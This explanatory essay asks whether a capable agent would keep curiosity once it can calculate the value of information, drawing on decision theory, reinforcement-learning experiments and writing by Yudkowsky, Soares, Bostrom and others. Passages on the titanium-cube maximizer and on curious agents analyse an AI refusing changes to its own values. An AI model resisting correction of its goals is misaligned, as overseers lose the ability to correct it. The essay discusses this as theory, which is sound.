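# Whether a capable agent would keep curiosity once it can calculate the value of information

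## Curiosity, the value of information, and means and ends

Curiosity is the desire to find something out whether or not the answer has any known use. People have it, many animals seem to have it, and since about 1990 computer scientists have built versions of it into learning programs. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, gives a different reason to seek information, which is that it can improve choices. An agent (any person, animal or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) can estimate the value of a piece of information beforehand by asking how much better its choices would turn out with the information than without it. The two motives often lead to the same behaviour, but people disagree about whether an agent that became very good at estimating this value would still want to find things out for their own sake.

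Suppose someone crossing a field notices an odd-looking patch of ground but has no reason to think that anything important lies under it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this case in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on the risks of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A curious person may dig just to find out what is there. An agent that only calculates would first estimate the value of digging. If it judges that one such patch in 500 hides something worth $1,000, then digging is worth $2 on average. The agent digs only if it values the ten minutes of digging at less than $2. The curious person will occasionally find a treasure that the calculating agent has left in the ground, but over many fields the calculating agent should still do better overall, provided that its estimates are good and take little effort to make.

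People disagree about whether an agent that can calculate the value of information would keep its curiosity. Some hold that a capable agent doesn't need curiosity, because it can use the calculation to decide what to investigate. Others reply that every real agent has limited time and memory and so does better with a drive to explore, or that habits of inquiry that begin as a means become things the agent cares about. Competition between agents, or the people who design them, might also keep curiosity in place. An agent that already had the drive might be able to remove it through self-modification, which means changing its own goals, drives or decision procedure.

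### Means and ends

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. Instrumental value is the worth of something as a means to what the agent wants. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a man who wants to give his sister penicillin only because he wants her to live and expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, but he would still want her to live just as much.

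The same essay puts this into a small formal model. Only outcomes have utilities, which are numbers for how good they are. The utility is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability given the action. The sister lives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, withholding it has 0.3, and the agent gives it. Nothing in this model corresponds to instrumental value, because actions lead straight to outcomes, with no intermediate steps for the agent to want.

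Instrumental values reappear when an agent has to plan through a chain of events. If some state B nearly always leads to C, an agent that wants C can look for ways to bring about B without working out the whole chain each time. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as just this kind of shortcut, which an agent should drop wherever B does not lead to C. For example, drivers want the car door open so they can get in, but they would not rip it off to open it. They also don't need a terminal value for open doors to keep getting into their cars.

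Knowledge is an obvious candidate for such a shortcut because it regularly serves so many ends. An agent could treat "find out more" as a standing subgoal and seldom go wrong. The question for curiosity is whether this remains a subgoal, which the agent would drop when it stopped being useful. People find this hard to settle about themselves by introspection. English uses "want" for both means and ends, and Yudkowsky thinks the distinction is hardly clearer in the human brain. In his view, people cannot list which of their values derive from which others, and probably do not even store the history.

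A learned heuristic is a rule of behaviour that an agent acquired because it worked, and can follow without knowing why it works. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people become very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, mildly curious about discoloured soil, and not at all curious that their hands are still attached in the morning. They credit evolution with this ranking, which nobody had to reason out. A proxy is something an agent pursues, or a trainer rewards, because it usually goes along with what matters. Novelty is a proxy because new things are more likely than familiar ones to teach an agent something it can use, though many new things are useless.

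A curiosity drive is a built-in or trained motive that makes finding things out rewarding in itself, so an agent with the drive treats learning as an end. Evolution may have favoured the drive, or an engineer may have installed it, only because learning tends to help with survival or with some task, but the agent need not know or care why it has the drive.

### What a piece of information is worth

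The standard measure of the value of information goes back to *Information Value Theory* (1966) by Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis. Howard imagined a company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and asked what it should pay a clairvoyant who could reveal the lowest rival bid. With that knowledge, the company would bid just under its rival, or stay out if the rival's price was below its own expected costs. The company should pay at most the profit it expects with this knowledge minus the profit it expects from the best bid it can make without it.

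In general, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by its own goals if it learns something before it chooses. In symbols, for a question X with possible answers x and for available actions a:

value of X = Σ P(x) · max E[U(a) | x] − max E[U(a)]

Here P(x) is the probability that the answer is x, and E[U(a) | x] is the expected utility of action a given that answer. The sum is over answers, and each maximum is over actions. The left-hand term is the expected value of the best choice after learning the answer, and the right-hand term is the expected value of the best choice now. An agent that uses explicit calculation rather than curiosity estimates the value of information by reasoning about consequences, with no reward for learning itself.

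Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option that yields 5 and a risky one that yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is worth 4 on average, so without further information the agent takes the safe one. If it can find out in advance whether the risky option will succeed, it takes that option when it will yield 10 and the safe one otherwise, which gives an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The information is therefore worth 2, and the agent should be willing to give up anything less than that to get it.

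Most real information is less than certain. If the agent can only get a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, a favourable result raises the chance of the 10 from 40 to about 73 per cent. That makes the risky option better, and choosing according to the test yields 6 on average, so the test is worth 1, half as much as certainty. If the test is right only 60 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the chance to exactly one half, the two options tie, and the test is worth nothing. It still carries some information, so either result would rightly shift the agent's beliefs, but never far enough to make another choice better.

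A fact that could not change the agent's choice is worth 0, however interesting it may be. This is the clearest difference between the calculation and human curiosity. A curious person might want to know why the risky option succeeds when it does, who thought of it, or whether it succeeded for somebody else last year. The formula gives these answers value only if they could change which option the agent chooses, now or in a later choice it foresees. An agent seldom knows every decision it will face. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, shows how to extend the definition to this case by having the agent assign probabilities to the decisions it may face and average over them as well. A fact with no present use can therefore have a positive value even for an agent that never wants to know anything for its own sake.

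### When free information can hurt

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which maximizes expected utility never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. The result seems plausible because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The observation raises its expected utility unless a single option would be best whatever the observation showed. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability that rests on more evidence is a better guide than one that rests on less. Torsell (2024) goes through the proof and its history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

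The proof depends on the order of two operations, adding across the possible results and picking the best option. Each option has a number for each result, which is the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the option given that result. In the example above, the safe option has 2 if the risky one would pay and 3 if it would not, and the risky option has 4 and 0. An agent that looks first can pick the larger number for each result, 4 and then 3, for a total of 7. An agent that does not look has to pick one option for both results, and the better of the two totals is 5. Choosing separately can never give a lower total, since the agent that looks can still pick the same option every time. Good was not the first to see this. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and other versions in an unpublished note by Frank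 Ramsey and in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

The theorem is about what an agent can expect before it gets information, and true information can still mislead in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. Going out is worth 7 on average, so the agent's best choice is to stay in. If it learns that it is not raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so it goes out. If the day is in fact windy, it gets 6, when it would have got 8 without the information. But before the agent knows the answer, asking whether it will rain raises its expectation from 8 to about 9.3.

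The word "free" is an important qualification. When learning uses time, money or computation, Pettigrew's remedy is to subtract the value of those resources from the value of the information, and the result can favor either learning or not learning. There are also exceptions in which the information is free and the agent should still turn it down, for several different reasons.

Sometimes learning changes the options themselves. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography and can look up the murderer's name before choosing between them. Looking would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers to choose without looking.

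Other exceptions depend on how the evidence arrives. Good's proof requires evidence that picks out the one true alternative from a fixed set. Pettigrew gives a case without that structure. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If it is rose or teal, its owner will tell you "rose or teal"; if it is ochre, the owner will tell you "teal or ochre". A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it is not. Before hearing anything, you should refuse the bet, because it loses a third of a unit on average. But if you update only on the content of either statement, you will put the chance of teal at one half and accept. You would therefore always take a bet that loses on average, and would do better not to hear the statement.

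The agent may also doubt itself. The proof assumes an agent that is certain it will revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule, which sets the new probability of a claim equal to its old probability given the evidence. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on the horses. If you think there is some chance that you will be taken in, listening can have a negative expected value. This holds even if you would in fact have weighed the stranger's words perfectly, because you cannot be sure of that in advance.

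The remaining exceptions concern agents that follow a different decision theory. Many people would rather bet on an urn with known proportions than on one with unknown proportions, and this dislike of ambiguity can conflict with expected utility. Pettigrew shows that people with the usual pattern of these preferences would in some choices pay to avoid learning a relevant fact, as would agents following some theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, reach a similar result for agents whose beliefs or desires are too imprecise to be represented by single numbers. The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it would be evidence for and not only by what it would cause. In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box only if she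 foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. You may look inside before choosing. But people who look go on to take both prizes whatever they see, and the predictor knew this, so evidential decision theory advises you not to look, because looking is strong evidence that the box is empty.

Neth argues that it is too quick to count these results against the rival theories on the ground that refusing free evidence is absurd, since ordinary expected utility maximizers can also have reason to refuse it. The exceptions matter less to the question about curiosity than one might think. Even where Good's theorem holds without qualification, it gives an agent a reason to accept free facts, not to go looking for them. A standard agent will not pay even the smallest price for a fact that cannot affect any choice.

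### Curiosity as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A curiosity drive in such a program takes the form of a curiosity reward, which is extra reward for what is novel, surprising or informative. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this idea since 1990 and reviews the successive versions in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). All of them split the program's reward into an external part, which comes from the task (a penalty for bumping into a wall, say), and an internal part, which the program generates when it learns. The program tries to maximize the two together, or the internal part alone where the task gives no reward.

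The versions differ in how they measure learning. In 1990 the program contained a predictor of its own future inputs, and the curiosity reward was proportional to the predictor's error, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. But errors due to pure chance never shrink, so in 1991 Schmidhuber began to reward the predictor's improvement instead. A 1995 version measured information gain, the distance between the program's probabilities before and after an observation. By 2008 Schmidhuber had put the principle in terms of compression. A program that discovers a regularity in its past observations can store them in fewer bits, and the curiosity reward is the number of bits saved.

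These rewards can speed up learning. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 1991 program learned toy environments of just over 100 states about ten times faster than a program that explored at random, though these environments were very small and random exploration is a very weak baseline. A 2017 system by Pathak and colleagues also rewarded prediction error, but only for features of the scene that the program's actions could affect or that could affect the program. It worked directly from images and learned to explore even where the environment gave no reward.

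None of these measures depends on what the program is trying to achieve, so they can differ widely from the value of information. In the two-option example, finding out whether the risky option will pay removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty and is worth 2, while finding out how a stranger's fair coin landed removes 1 bit and is worth 0. A program that goes by information gain alone will rank the coin slightly higher.

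According to Schmidhuber, a program with unlimited computing power would discover for itself how much exploration helps, so it would not need a special curiosity reward. The case for building in that reward applies to agents with limited computation, memory, foresight or knowledge, which other writers call bounded agents, particularly when rewards from the task are rare.

### A repeated choice

The two are easiest to compare in a choice that an agent makes repeatedly, between exploration, which means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the best option known so far. According to Amin and colleagues, an agent that sees only a small part of its environment will decide badly because it knows too little, while one that is always gathering knowledge gives up immediate reward. A common but crude compromise is for the agent to take the best action it knows most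 of the time and a random one occasionally. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the textbook version of the problem as a set of levers with unknown payoffs and too little time to pull them all. The best strategy there is to explore for a while, then settle on one lever until time runs out.

An example with two levers, or "arms", shows how this works. The known arm gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. The untried arm gives either 0.8 per pull, with probability 0.3, or 0.2 per pull, with probability 0.7, and a single pull reveals which. That first pull gives an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, which is 0.12 less than the known arm gives. The agent then stays with the new arm if it gives 0.8 and otherwise returns to the known arm, so each later pull gives an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. With N pulls left, the expected total is 0.38 + 0.59(N − 1) if the agent tries the new arm and 0.5N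 if it stays with the known one.

| Pulls left (N) | Keep to the known arm | Try the new arm first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.69 | +0.69 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 58.79 | +8.79 |

Trying the new arm loses 0.12 of reward once and gains 0.09 on every pull after that, so an agent that calculates will try it only when at least three pulls remain (N ≥ 3). The agent has no liking for new arms, and if someone told it that this arm was bad, it would have no further reason to try it.

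An agent might instead look only one step ahead but receive a fixed bonus for pulling an arm it has never tried. It then compares 0.5 with 0.38 plus the bonus. If the bonus is above 0.12, it tries the new arm at every N, even on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. If the bonus is below 0.12, it never tries the arm, and with 100 pulls to go it forgoes 8.79 in reward. The bonus is a proxy for the value of information, and no fixed bonus gets every case right because that value depends on the horizon (how many pulls remain).

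An agent here loses at most 0.12 if its curiosity bonus is too large, but can lose 8.79 if it is too small. The case for erring on the side of curiosity depends on there being one new arm with a fair chance of being good. Suppose instead that there are ten untried arms, each with only a 1 per cent chance of paying 0.8, and 20 pulls left. An agent that calculates the value of information tries none of them and collects 10. An agent with a bonus of 0.3 tries them one by one until it finds a good arm or runs out of new ones, and loses about 2.4 of that 10 on average.

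A designer could repair the bonus in the two-arm case by making it grow with the horizon. With a bonus of 0.09 for each pull left after the current one, the one-step agent would make the same choice as the calculating agent at every N. To get that figure, though, the designer has to do the calculation that the bonus was meant to replace, multiplying the probability that the new arm is good by how much better it would then be than the old one.

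## The case that a capable agent needs no curiosity

An agent that can calculate what information is worth seems to have no use for a curiosity bonus. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in response to the hope that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task) would inevitably share human feelings and so treat people well. A convergent goal is one that helps with so many different ends that most capable agents would adopt it. Gathering information is convergent, but they argue that enjoying it is not. Bostrom (2012) had already made this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will*. He expected agents with very different final goals to seek many kinds of information as a means to those goals, though an agent "might not value knowledge and understanding for their own sakes".

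### A false choice

Any agent that wants to predict and steer the world has to investigate things it does not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but they point out that people also enjoy following their curiosity, approve of that enjoyment, and even feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. Each of these reactions depends on further machinery in the human brain, and culture strengthens them by teaching people to admire curiosity.

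Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable AI without curiosity would not need to give itself any, because it could investigate things when it expected the results to help with whatever else it wanted. They agree that the AI would do well to choose delight in discovery if the only alternative were no interest in learning at all. Knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw, which is probably why curiosity evolved, and an agent that never looked into anything might die because of some fact it had not learned.

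Information with no foreseeable use is the difficult case for this argument. The textbook formula adds up the benefits of knowing particular answers, so it gives little guidance to an agent that cannot say what the answers might be, whereas a curious person looks anyway. But anyone who raises this difficulty has already noticed that investigating certain kinds of things for no special reason is sometimes useful, and an agent without curiosity could notice it too. It could review cases in which curiosity proved useful, form a general concept of information that is valuable for non-obvious reasons, and then pursue such information deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might always investigate a strange squawking noise, investigate discoloured soil only when that takes little effort, and refine the policy as results come in.

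Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 oddities that people investigated for no particular reason, and ten of them turned out to matter, each worth $300. Investigating an oddity is then worth $3 on average. If 100 of the oddities were strange noises indoors, and eight of those mattered, then investigating a strange noise indoors is worth $24 on average, and investigating any other oddity is worth about 67 cents. The agent has estimated the value of information for whole classes of question without being able to list the answers to any of them.

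An agent like this could be hard to tell from a curious one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to experiment randomly with its surroundings, look into minor anomalies and set aside time to think about subjects that seem unimportant, because experience has shown that doing so is useful in the long run.

They also expect it to adapt much faster than evolved curiosity can. Natural selection needed an enormous number of examples to shape what people find interesting, and it did so long before science existed. For most of history, people were content to believe that an angry Thor threw lightning. Students today often find the mathematical account of lightning dull, though it is far more useful than the myth. An agent good at predicting which knowledge will be useful could have seen the value of physics from a few early successes and pursued it without having to find it fun.

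The lightning example is good evidence that human curiosity is poorly suited to acquiring modern knowledge, and so that a better policy is possible, but it is weaker evidence that calculation would have led anyone to discover physics in the first place. Much of the record the agent is supposed to learn from exists because curious people and animals investigated things before they had any evidence that doing so would be useful. An agent can use that record without being curious itself, but an agent with no record would have to start by guessing what is worth investigating.

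### Three things called curiosity

Soares drew the central distinction in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023). He thinks people confuse three things when they argue about whether an AI would be curious. The first is curiosity as "something Fun, that we care about for its own sake", where the capital F marks the sort of thing that makes life worth living. The second is "an evolved drive, that evolution used to implement certain adaptive behaviors in us". The third is just "a series of behaviors that are useful (in certain contexts)" for working out how the world is.

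Soares grants that an AI will probably need the behaviors of curiosity to achieve anything difficult. It will have to notice when something surprises or confuses it, and keep its attention there until it has an explanation it can use. But he argues that it doesn't follow that the AI will care about curiosity as an end, and he suspects that it won't. The behaviors don't even imply a drive to be curious, since a drive is only one way of producing them.

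He compares curiosity to the fear of death. An AI that wants to fetch the coffee must avoid being hit by a truck on the way, but it doesn't need to fear death to do that. It can reason that it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked, and reject any plan that involves walking into traffic.

An agent that explores only as a means to other goals doesn't have to work out its reasons afresh each time, which would be slow. A comment under the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, separates the question of whether an agent cares about something for its own sake from the question of whether it reasons from first principles each time or follows a habit it worked out earlier. People have thousands of such habits and drop them easily. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five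 years, but switched after hearing that another kind was better and thinking about it briefly. By this account, an agent could look into oddities out of habit, with hardly any deliberation, and still have no curiosity drive. The commenter concludes that a trained AI no longer needs curiosity once its strategic competence and its grasp of its own thinking pass some level, because seeing that it ought to explore is no harder than working out quantum mechanics.

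### Pawns, car doors and titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and Soares use two comparisons to argue that an agent that does not need curiosity would not want it either. A chess player can win without a separate urge to protect pawns, and will probably play better by protecting them only when that helps to win. A drug that delighted drivers whenever they opened a car door would not make them better at buying groceries, and might make them worse if they kept opening and closing the door without getting in. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would see a pill that made it feel curious in much the same way.

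Both comparisons assume that the agent already does the job well. An agent can easily tell when to open a car door, so a liking for opening doors could only get in the way. But judging whether a question is worth pursuing can be very hard, and an agent that did this badly might benefit from an inclination to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by specifying that the agent already takes the non-obvious value of information into account.

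An agent can choose well without pleasure playing any part in its choices, so a superintelligence could understand how good curiosity feels and still not want the feeling. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players and is neither happy nor sad about it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that pain began as something like a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, and that evolution later built it into a general signal against repeating an action. A mind could learn not to repeat an action by prediction alone. It might have 200 strange preferences, add them up into a score, and pick whichever action it expects to score highest. When an action did worse than expected, it would revise its predictions without needing a painful feeling.

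They then simplify the case to an AI that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. This AI considers rebuilding itself so that it pursues happiness. It correctly foresees that it would then be happy and would never want to change back. It also foresees that its later self would spend some resources on happiness instead of cubes. It declines because it is choosing by the goal it has now.

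They reverse the case to show why the later self's approval carries no weight. An alien offers you a pill that will make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back, because that would mean fewer cubes. But that gives you no reason to take the pill, because you judge it by what you care about now. The cube maximizer judges a change to its own values the same way.

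Even an AI that cared about feeling good would have no special reason to choose curiosity. It could attach the good feeling to something closer to its current preferences, or turn the feeling up to the maximum and leave it there.

### Boredom

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent doesn't need to dislike repetition to keep looking for better ways of reaching its goals, though people often suppose it does. The trade-off between exploration and exploitation already gives it a reason to explore. Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but cannot calculate in advance which kind is the tastiest. With a billion galaxies at its disposal, it might spend its first million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvements had become negligible, it would switch all at once, turning the remaining galaxies into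 the best cheesecake it had found and eating that until the end of time.

The AI's search uses a billionth of its resources, so it is worthwhile if it improves the remaining cheesecakes by more than about one part in a billion. The AI then stops exploring because there is hardly anything left to gain. It would not stagnate technologically either, since it could investigate every technology with the slightest chance of helping while it was still using up the first galaxy. It would know that a human would find its life unbearably dull, but it would not care.

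The result depends on this AI's goal. The AI values cheesecakes by their number, weighted by taste. A recipe's taste stays the same once the AI has learned it, and variety has no value in itself. The AI would have reason to keep testing if its tastes drifted, and it would never settle on a single recipe if it wanted variety. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect any real AI to have such a simple goal. They use the case to show that an agent can explore more thoroughly than any human ever has and still lack the preference for novelty that keeps people exploring afterwards. They think a mind that did not start with that preference would not adopt it.

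Bostrom notes that the sea squirt does something similar. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Once settled, it has much less information to process. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent that values knowledge and intelligence only as means may prefer to have less of them when acquiring or maintaining them takes a lot of resources.

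### When curiosity pays, and who has to have it

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes a different argument in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which appears on Branwen's own site and as a long comment under Soares's post. Branwen starts from the premise that training gives a neural network only the abilities that raise its reward in the environment where it learns. Curiosity is one such ability, and in Branwen's view it is useful, and so emerges, only when four conditions all hold. The environment must be too novel and unpredictable for fixed behaviour to cope with, but predictable enough that some of what is learned is useful later. The learner must be able to turn knowledge into reward. Plants cannot, and Branwen thinks that plant-eating animals do so only to a small extent, which would explain why they are not very curious. The learner must also live long enough for the benefits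 of learning to outweigh the effort, which is more often true of the young than the old. Finally, it must have a memory.

Branwen offers these conditions as generalizations, with little evidence beyond such examples, but they fit the calculations well. The lifespan condition is the same as the result in the two-lever example, where trying the new lever was worthwhile only with at least three pulls left. But because the conditions match the calculations, they describe when exploring is worthwhile for any agent, including one that calculates, and don't show whether an agent will explore because of a drive or a calculation.

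Branwen's comment goes on to argue that curiosity may be dispensable, as play would be for a robot cat. A kitten has to play because it must learn to pounce before its life depends on it, and nobody can copy a grown cat's skills into its brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its own body within seconds or minutes. A network can also learn from existing records, including vast amounts of video of people doing foolish things, and it can train in simulations varied enough to prepare it for the real world. A large fleet of machines may run into enough unusual cases by accident, and a little random behaviour may supply the rest. A network trained like this might look curious because it sometimes gathers information, but it would place no value on information itself, and it would pass up chances to explore that an observer expected it to take.

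If none of that is enough, a population of agents can explore by posterior sampling. The agents pool their experience and use it to assign a probability to each hypothesis about the world. Each agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were certainly true until the agent succeeds or fails. The agents then update the shared probabilities based on the outcome. Branwen compares the individual agents to closed-minded fanatics, which is close to the opposite of curious.

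Suppose ten agents that share their experience face the two levers, and the new one has a 30 per cent chance of being better. None of them wants to find out about the new lever, but each has a 30 per cent chance of drawing the hypothesis that it is better, and pulls it if so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. On average three agents try it, at an expected loss of 0.12 each, or 0.36 in all. In the next round all ten can use what those three learned, which is worth about 0.87 to the group. The group therefore recovers its expected loss by the second round, whereas a single agent would need a third.

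Branwen calls posterior sampling optimal for a population. It falls a little short in this small example, because one agent could have settled the question but three explore on average. The example also shows that sharing makes information more valuable, since ten agents benefit from one discovery. But sharing removes the need for each agent to have its own motive to explore. The exploration now comes from the procedure that assigns the hypotheses, and someone has to design that procedure or train the system until it develops one.

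### From "not needed" to "absent"

Yudkowsky and Soares's firmest claim is that an AI that lacks curiosity but already handles the value of information well would not make itself curious. The cube case supports this for any agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an agent that gains others' trust by visibly adopting a new goal.

They are also fairly confident that AIs will not care about human curiosity in particular, which they regard as one quaint and inefficient method among many. They argue that a mind can be effective in enormously many ways, so an AI is unlikely to hit on the human one. This is a good argument against an AI having specifically human curiosity. It is much weaker against the broader possibility that an AI will have some liking for finding things out, because a great many different minds would fit that description.

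They are more cautious about AIs that start out with a curiosity drive, saying only that such an AI "might well" replace the drive with a calculation. They consider pure calculation the most likely method for a superintelligence, though not guaranteed, because it is efficient and would keep the AI from being distracted by useless puzzles. For AIs that merely become smart enough to investigate what they don't understand, they expect a third mechanism, neither human curiosity nor pure calculation. They concede that large language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as people did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. In a companion piece, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they say that a superintelligence probably would not value interestingness by default,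 then discuss one that does.

The claim that calculation would replace curiosity rests on efficiency. Whatever an AI wants, it can get more of it by using its resources well, so it faces steady pressure to adopt more efficient ways of finding things out. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares limit this pressure to AIs that "don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". This leaves a large exception, because an agent that values discovery for its own sake does prefer it that way.

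Suppose an agent values any new piece of knowledge at 0.5, apart from its uses. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky option, it would give up as much as 2.5 to learn whether the risky one will turn out well, 2 for being able to choose better and 0.5 for the knowledge itself. It would also give up as much as 0.5 to learn how a stranger's coin landed. Its arithmetic is correct. An agent without curiosity would consider the 0.5 wasted, but this agent gets knowledge it wants in return. Bostrom notes that the standard formula assumes that knowledge has no final value, so an agent's skill with the formula is not evidence that the agent places no final value on knowledge.

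If a curious agent were offered a change that would remove its interest in discovery, it would foresee that its later self would learn less, which is a loss by its present values. It would therefore have the same kind of reason to refuse as the cube maximizer had to refuse happiness, although whether agents do keep their drives in this way depends on the theory of self-modification. Bostrom's own view of intelligence also allows a capable agent to stay curious, since he holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and a love of discovery is one such goal.

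The argument shows that a sufficiently capable agent can do without curiosity. Concluding that it will have none requires a further premise about where its goals come from. Either the agent never acquires a liking for discovery, or it acquires one, regards it only as a tool, and later gives it up. The commenter on Millidge's talk agrees that a competent AI doesn't need curiosity, but also regards innate drives as highly robust, unlike habits that an agent has worked out for itself. If so, it is harder to take for granted that the agent would give up its liking for discovery. A reader of Soares's post doubts that the agent would never acquire one. This reader grants that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but thinks a curiosity drive is a very effective way of becoming a superintelligence in the first place.

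## The case that limited agents do better with a curiosity drive

An agent that estimates the value of information well enough does not need a curiosity drive. But real agents have limited foresight and memory, and often a poor model of their surroundings. Researchers at the University of Michigan and their collaborators have shown that such an agent can do better at its designer's goal if it pursues a different one. In several of their experiments, adding a form of curiosity improved the agent's performance.

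### Choosing what an agent should want

People who build learning programs usually reward them for exactly what they want done. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the objective by which a designer judges an agent from the reward that the agent pursues. Evolution can stand in for the designer, with reproductive success as the objective and built-in likes and dislikes as the reward. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that makes a given agent do best by the objective:

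r* = argmax E[F(h)], over the available rewards r

Here h is the agent's whole life history when it pursues r in an environment drawn at random from those it might face, and F(h) is the designer's score for that history. The agent tries to maximize r, while the designer cares about r only for its effect on F.

The designer's objective is itself one of the available rewards, so the best of them can never do worse than the objective. It is less obvious that another reward could do better, because an agent that is bad at pursuing the designer's objective will generally be bad at pursuing other things too, as Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem*.

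An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a limited agent can benefit from a reward that differs from its actual goal. A simple learning program moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raises its score, but it cannot eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some other rewards made the program thirsty far less often, but it then ate less. With unlimited time, the program could have learned that drinking is a means to eating, but in a limited life it ate more if thirst was penalized from the start.

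Sorg cites an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, that many people fear a snake even after being told it is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal, so evolution gave them a general fear. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would leave more descendants if it wanted only descendants. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to play and exploration, which help an animal only indirectly.

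### Looking a few steps ahead

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on agents whose limits they could adjust. In their first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows into corridors that connect only at the left side. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The bird can always see where the worm is. Under the designer's objective, each worm eaten is worth one point.

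The bird learns from experience where each action takes it, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. No worm is ever more than 8 planning steps away. A bird that plans fewer than 8 steps ahead sometimes cannot foresee reaching any worm, even though it can see one. Every action then looks equally good, so it picks at random.

The bird gets the added reward for doing things it has not done recently. For each action in each place, the reward equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. An action last taken there two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the mixture of this reward and the reward for eating that led the bird to eat the most worms. They then ran the bird 200 times, for 200,000 steps each time, and compared it with a bird rewarded only for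 eating.

The added reward helped greatly at planning depths between 0 and 8, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two more steps of planning. It made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that does not plan acts at random whatever its reward, or from depth 8 onward, because the bird rewarded only for eating already behaved optimally.

This answers Sorg's puzzle about how a different goal can help an agent that is just as limited in pursuing that goal as its original one. The worm may be too many steps away for the bird to plan for, but there is always some action nearby that the bird has not taken lately. Pursuing those actions takes the bird through the corridors systematically until a worm is close enough to plan for.

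### When the food is hidden

The second experiment used the same grid, but the bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square. This bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it was limited because it treated what it could currently observe as everything there was to know. It therefore did not keep track of which corridor ends it had already found empty.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
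|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Planning with its changing beliefs about where the worm is | 0.1153 |

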